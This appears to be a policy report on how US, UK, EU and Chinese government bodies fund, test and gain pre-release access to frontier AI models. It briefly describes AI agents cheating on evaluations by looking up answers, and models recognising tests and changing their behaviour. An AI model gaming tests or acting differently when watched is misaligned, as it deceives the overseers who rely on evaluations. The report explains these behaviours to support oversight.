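# Government bodies that fund and monitor frontier AI projects, and how far they check developers

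## What these government bodies are and what they can do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the projects that build them. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and, when connected to the right tools, carry out tasks on other computers. Only a few organisations build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Governments fund some of this work, buy and test the resulting models, and investigate accidents, and some can order a model off the market. Most of the bodies that do these jobs are only a few years old, and their powers over developers vary widely.

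A frontier project starts with a training run, in which many thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Staff then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and add filters that block some questions and answers. The public gets only the finished product. A chemist with an ordinary account who asks about nerve agents and gets a refusal learns very little about what the model can do, because the refusal may come from a filter that someone who stole the weights wouldn't have. To find out, a tester needs the model with the filters off. The company may also have a stronger model that only its own staff use, which outsiders can't test if they don't know it exists.

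To check a developer, a government body needs access to logs and staff as well as the model. AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) sometimes cheat on tests, for instance by looking up the answer, and a tester usually has to read the log of what the agent did to catch it. Staff know things the logs don't record, such as which tests the company dropped and who decided to release the model anyway.

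Government bodies don't need a developer's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. The US government's testing centre, for example, needed no permission to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The evaluation appears in the news list of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But downloading a model doesn't give these bodies access to its training records or the engineers who built it.

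Outsiders are also short of researchers and computing power. Emma Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She is arguing for publicly funded independent laboratories, so she has a reason to stress the shortage, but her account of access is specific. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gets OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and receives computing credits from the labs it works with. Groups without such relationships often can't get full access to models or training data.

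### Five roles, often in the same hands

A funder pays for research or equipment and can attach conditions to the money. The US National Science Foundation is one, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of research in the field. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term US federal agencies have had to use for artificial intelligence since an order of 29 September 2026. It does not mean AI that surpasses humans.)

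A customer buys the use of a finished model and can reject one it distrusts. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, is a customer of Anthropic. RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026) reports that the agency got around a Pentagon ban on the company to use Anthropic's Mythos model. This detail needs some caution because RedState is a partisan outlet and was relaying another publication's report, which drew on former officials.

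The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which evaluated DeepSeek's model, mainly tests what models can do and how easily their safeguards fail.

An investigator looks into what led to an accident or a complaint. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, can compel a company to hand over documents and answer questions.

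A regulator sets or enforces rules that bind developers whether or not they agreed to them. The EU AI Office does this for general-purpose models in Europe.

One body can hold several of these roles. The US Commerce Department holds at least three, as a funder, tester and regulator. NIST, which is part of the department, lists a $500 million award from Commerce's semiconductor research office to SandboxAQ, a company working on AI and quantum technology. NIST also lists CAISSI's model evaluations and an agreement under which CAISSI helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. CAISSI is still a tester under that agreement, and the purchasing agency is its customer. Commerce also regulates exports of sensitive technology through licensing.

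The centre also promotes AI adoption. A March 2026 slide deck (NIST, 2026) lists the spread of AI through the US economy first among the centre's focus areas, with secure deployment further down.

### From safety institutes to security bodies

The testing institutes date from November 2023, when the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain turned a task force from earlier that year into the AI Safety Institute. The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute at the summit and placed it in NIST, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Developers would let government scientists test a model before release, and the scientists would share their findings with them. The two institutes later ran joint pre-deployment tests, which appear in NIST's news archive.

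Both governments then turned towards security. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, not bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement that appears in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The American body's third name, CAISSI, followed the September 2026 order on terminology. By 30 September, one day after the order, NIST's general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*.

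These bodies' testing has changed less than their names. The joint tests of 2024 already covered biology and hacking, which are still central to the work. But the bodies dropped the wider list of harms, and Hatheway objects to this because an evaluator that looks only at national security has no findings to report on privacy or the reliability of information.

### Who they answer to

A government body's power over a developer can come from statute, contract or consent. A statute binds a company whether or not it agrees. A contract binds a company because it took government money, and the government's main threat is to stop paying. Power based on consent lasts only as long as the company keeps cooperating.

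CAISSI, a centre at NIST, works with developers through voluntary agreements. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make these agreements and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and it is "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. In 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

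CAISSI formally answers to NIST and the Commerce Department, but who it answers to in practice is less clear. The administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. In November, two former government officials said the White House had recently asked for informal reporting, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

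The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center began as the AI Security Center, which the agency's outgoing director, Paul Nakasone, announced in September 2023, according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Its mission is to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* lists partnerships, threat intelligence and best practices, but no power to compel developers to do anything. The centre answers to the NSA's director, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department and works under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence, as TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work?* explains. Separately, the NSA director decides which models are covered by Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary government access to certain models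 before release.

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Susie Wiles was chief of staff at the time, and Trump gave the post to Stephen Miller from 9 November, according to Whisnant's *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (2026).

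The Force relies on the president's power to direct his own agencies, and it has no known power over companies. The White House had published no details of its powers when the first accounts appeared, so those accounts depend on a copy of its charter obtained by the Wall Street Journal and Politico, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The charter gives the group 120 days to report on AI risks and on the dangers of too much regulation, which puts the deadline in February 2027 at the earliest, counting from the October announcement. The group must also consider whether the law should require AI labs to notify the government of security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress has not authorised the plan, the Hindustan Times reported. She is right that this makes the Force less durable, since a later president could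 dissolve it with a signature. Its members do have powers of their own, however. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, also chairs the FTC, so the head of an investigating agency is helping to run a group whose stated purpose is to keep America in the lead.

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to Parliament through the department's minister. It tests frontier models and funds safety research. No statute gives it a right to access models, so it depends on agreements with developers, much as CAISSI does.

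The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Its powers come from the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's internet regulator. It answers to the central government and to a Communist Party commission under Xi Jinping. Its powers come from China's cybersecurity and data laws and from rules it issues. Since 2023, developers have had to complete a security assessment for public-facing generative AI services that could sway opinion.

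Of these six bodies, only the European and Chinese ones have statutory powers over a developer. The American and British testers rely on companies to give them access.

### What an external check needs

An external check is a body outside the developer that can learn what the developer is doing and change what happens next. Car safety is a useful comparison, one that the ABC News report also draws. The US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the results, shares them with the public and sets national standards. Courts can then review what the agency did. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned its decision to scrap a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, after insurers had sued. For AI the same chain has five links:

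1. Access: the body can reach the model, the records and the staff.
2. Competence: it has the people, computers and tests to make sense of them.
3. A finding: it reaches a definite conclusion, on record, and gets it to someone who can use it.
4. Authority to act: someone can delay, change or stop a project on the strength of that finding.
5. Review: a court, a legislature or another outsider can examine the action afterwards and correct it.

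A check works only if all five links hold, because strength in one doesn't make up for a gap in another. Excellent scientists can't test anything without access. If they have access and find something alarming, but nobody has authority to act, they can only report it to the developer, which decides what to do. If each link held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59 percent of the time.

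The links needn't all sit in one body. A testing centre can pass its finding to a department that issues licences, or to an agency that is about to buy the model, though a finding can get lost at each handover. Competence can also come from outside. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it produced through a partnership with CAISSI to help government agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. Borrowing tests is sensible for a small centre, but the government then has to be able to tell whether they are any good.

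The voluntary arrangements are weakest in the authority they give government bodies. In May 2026, the White House was reportedly considering having intelligence and cyber officials review models, but the review would not necessarily have blocked a release. Hatheway argued that looking at a model without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. That's mostly right, but it understates the effect of publicity. A published finding can drive away customers or prompt a legislature to act even when the tester has no legal power. This requires the findings to be published, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

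Courts can review an agency's decision for being too lenient as well as too strict. A developer that loses a product to a mistaken order needs somewhere to appeal. In the 1983 case, though, the agency had eased its demands on carmakers, and the court made it justify that decision. People tend to forget review because it comes last and looks like a protection for companies.

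## How governments fund AI projects and attach conditions

Governments fund AI projects through research grants, procurement contracts, prizes, computing time on public machines, and flexible agreements known in US law as "other transactions". The form of funding largely determines who picks the project, what the recipient has to report and what the funder may do with the results. It also affects how much of the recipient's work the funder sees, and a funder that sees very little can't act as an external check.

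### Research grants

A grant pays for research that the funder wants done but doesn't plan to own. Outside experts usually score the proposals, and officials make the final choice. In the United States the recipient files progress and spending reports. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 a university can normally keep the patents on inventions it makes under the grant, while the government gets a free licence to use them. The government can also use the data and writing the grant produces. Researchers generally decide what to publish, unless the grant terms restrict it.

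Governments sometimes look for money for AI projects in grant programmes they already run. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump gave the budget director 30 days to determine whether any federal programme had funds for applicants building AI tools to find software vulnerabilities.

Even a small grant can come with close supervision. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund is a £5 million programme, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and its grants run from £50,000 to £200,000. The institute's *Grants* sets out the terms. Universities and nonprofits first send an expression of interest. If they are shortlisted, one of the institute's researchers helps them write the full application. Winners attend regular progress meetings and report against financial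 and other measures. The institute pays monthly in arrears once it has the milestone reports, so research groups have to cover their costs first. It pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to build AI that does what people intend and stays under human control. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced its first 60 grants.

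More than 800 applications for alignment research funding came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Fewer than one applicant in 13 received funding. First-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Grantees may also receive cloud computing and advice from the institute's own alignment team.

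One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Its planned system has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can read the exchange. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying, among other things, how designers could shape an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This might make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

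Some of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents the gift as backing for the institute's "flagship" project. The other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and several charities. The institute describes no role for the donors in choosing projects, and the grants go to outside researchers, so the arrangement is less worrying than if OpenAI paid the salaries of the people who test its models. But the institute would face a funding gap if OpenAI stopped giving.

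In February the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round of Alignment Project funding would open in the summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

### Procurement contracts

In procurement, a government buys a finished product. Purchasing officials choose the supplier under detailed rules, chiefly the Federal Acquisition Regulation in the United States, and the reporting mostly covers delivery and billing. An agency that buys commercial software normally gets much the same licence as any other customer. It can use the product, but it has no automatic right to see the weights, the training data or the developer's internal tests.

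In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) announced that each federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. An agency can't put much pressure on OpenAI by withholding a dollar, but it can stop using the product, which matters more to a company that wants the government as a long-term customer.

The Pentagon's bargaining power also comes from its size as a user. In May 2026 it signed contracts with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection AI, and it offers their products through an internal portal, GenAI.mil. More than 1.3 million of its personnel had used the portal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

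### Other transactions

Congress lets certain agencies fund research and prototypes through "other transactions", agreements that are neither standard procurement contracts nor grants. The Federal Acquisition Regulation doesn't apply, so the two sides can negotiate their own terms on accounting, patents and data. An agency that held a competition at the start can often go straight to a production contract if the prototype works. Technology companies like these agreements because they avoid much of the paperwork that traditional defence contractors deal with.

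The Pentagon used this route in July 2025 for agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), made the awards on its own authority and capped each at $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for military and office work. Anthropic said its share would include models fine-tuned, or trained further, on Defense Department data. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025), an entry in a database of federal awards, lists Anthropic's agreement as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards.

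A freedom-of-information lawsuit made public more than 400 pages of contract papers, though the government blacked out many passages. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their frontier models perform and where they expect the technology to go, and to run exercises in which staff try to predict the dangers of future models. In return, the Pentagon could give them test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.

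These briefings contain more than an ordinary customer learns, but the companies prepare them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. She prefers independent assessments. Her objection is sound, but a company's briefing is still useful to a buyer with the staff and access to test its claims.

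A funder can also use a contract to ask for weaker safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon under which the company would refine models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI says this version was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Intercept isn't a neutral party, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, but even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that refuses less.

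The final terms remain partly secret. A February 2026 amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section before release, so outsiders can't tell who oversees what.

### One defence programme from call to decision

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky early research with military uses. In 2026 it launched CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning (software that reaches conclusions by explicit logical steps). Machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which slows its adoption in critical military work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. CLARA's awards are small, but DARPA manages them in its typical way.

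1. The call. DARPA published it on 10 February. Every award would be an other transaction for a prototype, worth at most $2 million over both phases, according to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026). The cap includes any money the recipient puts in.
2. The proposal. DARPA (2026) extended the deadline to 17 April. Under the parent announcement from DARPA, applicants also fill in a schedule of milestones and payments, so they propose their own tests of progress before they know whether they have won.
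3. Selection. In its published criteria DARPA asks whether a proposal identifies the main technical risks, serves the agency's mission and has a realistic budget. Reviewers also consider whether the applicant's restrictions on intellectual property would make it hard for the government to put the technology to use. A team that wants to keep everything to itself therefore hurts its own chances.
4. The award. DARPA aimed to make awards by 16 June and start work on 22 June. It can commit to the first phase alone or to both.
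5. Milestone reviews. The team delivers what it promised for each milestone and DARPA pays the agreed sum. In a comparable DARPA research agreement the terms also cover patents, data, foreign access to the technology and public release, according to a summary by Sweetspot, a company that tracks federal contracts.
6. The decision to continue. The first phase is a 15-month feasibility study, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* explains. DARPA can make the second phase, a proof of concept, depend on the outcome of the first. If the work started on the target date, the first phase ends in September 2027.

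For one of its office-wide calls, DARPA reviews a full proposal only if the applicant has sent an abstract and received an invitation (DARPA, 2025). According to Sweetspot, DARPA's DISCORD programme on AI for battlefield tactics has two 12-month phases, with evaluations and "down-selections" in which DARPA drops some of the teams.

Of these arrangements, milestone funding gives an official the clearest power to stop a project, because the official sees results at set times and can refuse the next payment. CLARA also requires participants to produce open-source software, which outsiders can inspect. But milestones cover only what the two sides wrote into the schedule, so a team could meet every target with a system that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. Milestone funding also works only if the recipient needs the next payment.

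### Prizes and computing time

In a prize competition, the organiser sets a task and pays for the winning result, which its judges choose. Contestants cover most of the cost and report little beyond their entries. The general US federal prize law bars an agency from taking a stake in a contestant's intellectual property without the contestant's written consent. The Pentagon also has its own prize law, so its terms can differ.

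In 2026, OpenAI entered a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge on drone swarms as part of a team led by Applied Intuition. OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. The Pentagon could learn from such a contest how well a model handles commands, but probably not much about how OpenAI trained the model or what else it can do.

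Public computing centres usually allocate computer time after a scientific review. At the US Energy Department's research facilities, users who intend to publish generally pay nothing, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost. This is an effective way to get research published, but it has little effect on frontier developers, which train their models on machines they own or rent.

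### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the main US programme for using AI in science. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. It began at the Energy Department, and the White House leads it. By July 2026, more than 15 agencies had made commitments totalling over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The agencies contribute research awards, datasets and facilities.

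The Energy Department selected 278 projects that month. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear plants. Selection doesn't guarantee funding, because the department still negotiates each award and can drop a project for any reason before paying.

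Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, says the 278 projects share up to $5 billion, probably by misreading the government-wide total. That would average about $18 million per project, but even the larger "Phase II" awards range from $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*. A Department of Energy newsletter also links to an announcement of only $293 million for the mission's science challenges.

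The National Science Foundation is putting $400 million over four years into 20 laboratories that researchers can operate remotely with AI, Skinner reports, and the Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) puts the department's first Genesis awards, made in December 2025, at over $320 million. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that these seemed to include programmes the department had already planned, some of which had opened in 2024.

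Genesis mostly pays people to apply AI, so it gives the government little leverage over the companies that build frontier models. Some of the support goes from industry to the government. The Department of Energy (2026) said that partners had committed more than $800 million in computing, access to AI models, expertise and cash. The department can't easily threaten to defund companies that are giving it computing and models. To receive a Phase II award, a team must include both a national laboratory and an industry partner.

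### Europe and China

The European Union helps model builders mainly by providing computing time. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU runs with participating countries, buys supercomputers and had chosen 19 sites as "AI Factories" by October 2025. Start-ups and researchers can apply to use them. In February 2025 the European Commission also launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, largely from private investors. The Commission intends €20 billion of this to fund "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These are targets, and the amount spent will depend on whether investors contribute.

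The European Commission has used computing time to encourage developers to release their models openly. In a 2024 competition, four start-ups shared a prize of €1 million and 8 million hours on European supercomputers. In return, they had to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings.

The Chinese state often invests by buying shares. In January 2025, state-backed investors set up a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. That March, city funds in Hangzhou joined a financing round of more than 1 billion yuan for Zhipu, now Z.ai. A shareholder can get votes and company information that a grant-maker usually can't, although it is hard to tell from outside how Chinese funds use them. DeepSeek, by contrast, started with money from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, and the government's hold over it comes from regulators.

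### How much leverage the money buys

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic looks large until one compares it with the company's income. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that the company had reached that level by the end of July. A run rate stretches recent revenue over a full year, so it isn't money already earned, and this one rests on a single unnamed source. Taking it at face value:

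$200 million ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.3 percent

At that rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 27 hours. The agreement runs for two years, so its share of annual revenue is closer to 0.15 percent.

Even that overstates the sum at stake, because a ceiling is the most the government may spend. When it signed, the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to Anthropic, which the company would take in over about 16 minutes. The commitment appears in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), published by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

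The comparison uses 2026 revenue for a 2025 agreement, which was larger relative to revenue at the start. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $10 billion in June 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, so the contract's $200 million ceiling equalled 2 percent of that. Fast growth has since reduced the government's financial leverage over these companies, although officials conceded nothing.

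A university group might have a £200,000 Challenge Fund grant as its only income. If it spends the money evenly over a year, it pays out nearly £17,000 a month before UK AISI reimburses it. If the institute rejects one milestone report, the group may be unable to pay its researchers, so it will attend the meetings and file the reports the grant requires. Funding conditions therefore constrain small research groups much more than they constrain the companies that build the most powerful models.

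The calculation leaves out much of what a government can give or withhold. A company needs security approval to work on classified networks, and it may need export licences for chips and permits for power plants and data centres. Government work can also attract private customers, since large companies often see it as a sign that a supplier is reliable, according to a news item carried by LexisNexis. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, it labelled the company a supply-chain risk and tried to shut it out of all government work, a far bigger threat than the loss of one agreement.

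Dependence also limits what the government can do. An agency that has built a model into its daily work has to retrain staff and replace software if it drops the supplier. The Pentagon reduced that problem in May by signing with seven companies, since it can switch between them more easily than it could replace a sole supplier.

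## How governments get access to models before release

Government funding gives officials little access to the largest developers' unreleased models, so they mostly have to ask for it. They want early access because a model's release helps attackers as well as customers. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and banks, a few weeks' notice gives defenders time to fix some of those flaws.

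The US government asks developers for access to models before release in two ways. CAISI signs testing agreements with individual companies, and since June 2026 Executive Order 14409 has provided for a separate process in which the NSA has the most authority.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

In Section 3 of the order, the White House told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to set up the access process within 60 days.

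Their first task was to build a benchmark, a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. They share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". They also had to choose the level of hacking skill at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects responses from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly welcomed the order. One of its researchers, Theo Bearman, would extend the benchmark to chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and to AI that speeds up AI research.

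The NSA director decides whether a particular model is covered. The director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement.

A developer can then give the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public launch. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to the government's access. The developer and the government choose the partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

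Section 3(c) bars using any of this to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials had fought for weeks over how mandatory the process should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But the clause limits only section 3. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and later that month the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to take two Anthropic models offline.

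The order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for work such as the benchmark, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The order sets only one time limit for handling a model, the 30-day maximum, so the other dates below are invented.

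| Day | What happens | Where the developer may decline | Where the government has no stated duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company asks whether Heron is a covered model. | It doesn't have to ask. | No deadline for a reply. |
| 2–14 | Officials run the classified benchmark on Heron. | It can refuse to supply the model. | No deadline for finishing, and no firm duty to share the result. |
| 15 | The NSA director decides that Heron is covered. | The decision doesn't oblige the company to do anything. | No deadline for deciding, and no duty to give reasons. |
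| 16 | The two sides settle the terms on secrecy and use. | It can reject the terms and keep the model. | No duty to agree to any particular terms. |
| 17–46 | The government has access to Heron for 30 days. | It can offer fewer days, or none. | No duty to reach a conclusion or report one to the company. |
| 40 | The two sides draw up a list of trusted partners. | It can object to a name or leave the talks. | No deadline for agreeing on a list, and no rule for settling disputes. |
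| 47 | Heron goes to the partners. | It can go ahead over officials' objections. | No duty to approve or object. |
| 75 | Heron goes on public sale. | It needs no permission. | No role in the decision. |

The order doesn't require officials to tell the company if they discover on day 30 that Heron could shut down a power grid, though they presumably would. It also doesn't require the company to delay the release. Bearman asked for the final framework to set out how companies should act on findings before they pass a model on.

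If officials don't respond, Heron's developer can go ahead, but it can't tell whether they are satisfied or just haven't finished. Their silence has no legal effect, whereas under a licensing law an agency's silence usually either blocks the product or lets it through after a set period.

The company might also skip the first step in good faith. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the benchmark is secret.

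A larger gap comes before day 1, while the company is using the model only internally. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the NSA to explicitly consider internal models, even those a company never plans to release. Heron could have written the company's code for months before anyone in government heard of it. If the company never planned to share the model, there would be no release date to count the 30 days back from.

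### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework, due by 1 August 2026, could have filled many of these gaps. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many observers expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, but the official said that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

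Officials went through the text with companies at the White House the next day. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed people who heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to state-of-the-art closed-source models that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies take part in each review, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to launch, not early versions. This makes testing more realistic because the model is nearly the same as the one the public will use, but it leaves less time to fix any problems testers find.

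During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the government would be asking companies to restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which goes well beyond the order. But the word could also refer to government employees, and outsiders can't tell which without the text.

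The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is hard to justify on security grounds. Before release, an open model is held on its developer's servers like any other. Nobody can recall it after release, so testing it beforehand matters more than it does for a closed model, which the developer can still change or withdraw.

Chinese labs, which make many of the best open models, probably wouldn't have volunteered for review anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion therefore matters most for American open-model developers, and may or may not help them. They avoid a review that could slow them down, but customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved", as Nolan reports.

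In September more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, according to The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that it had done so by early December.

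The administration's public attention had moved to the White House Accord, in which six companies promised on 29 September to adopt internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a turn away from the June order and towards a lighter approach. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, they set dates for auditors and board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House's account of that meeting doesn't mention access before release.

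### The testing agreements

CAISI's agreements are older than the order and cover more than hacking. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five companies, but Meta did not join.

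NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the best public description of this access. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

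NIST's announcement doesn't mention reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Testers can sometimes see from a trace that a model recognised a test and changed its behaviour, which they would miss if they saw only the final answer. The announcement also doesn't mention internal deployment, where companies use their own models. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, so it may have tested some that were already in use this way. But officials can't learn from laboratory tests what work a company gives a model or which systems the model can reach.

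NIST doesn't say how long the pre-deployment tests last. A developer could hand over a model two months or three days before launch, and both would count as pre-deployment access. Bearman says outside evaluators who work with frontier companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they get.

UK AISI's access also depends on agreements. In 2025 the British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are statements of intent that neither side can enforce.

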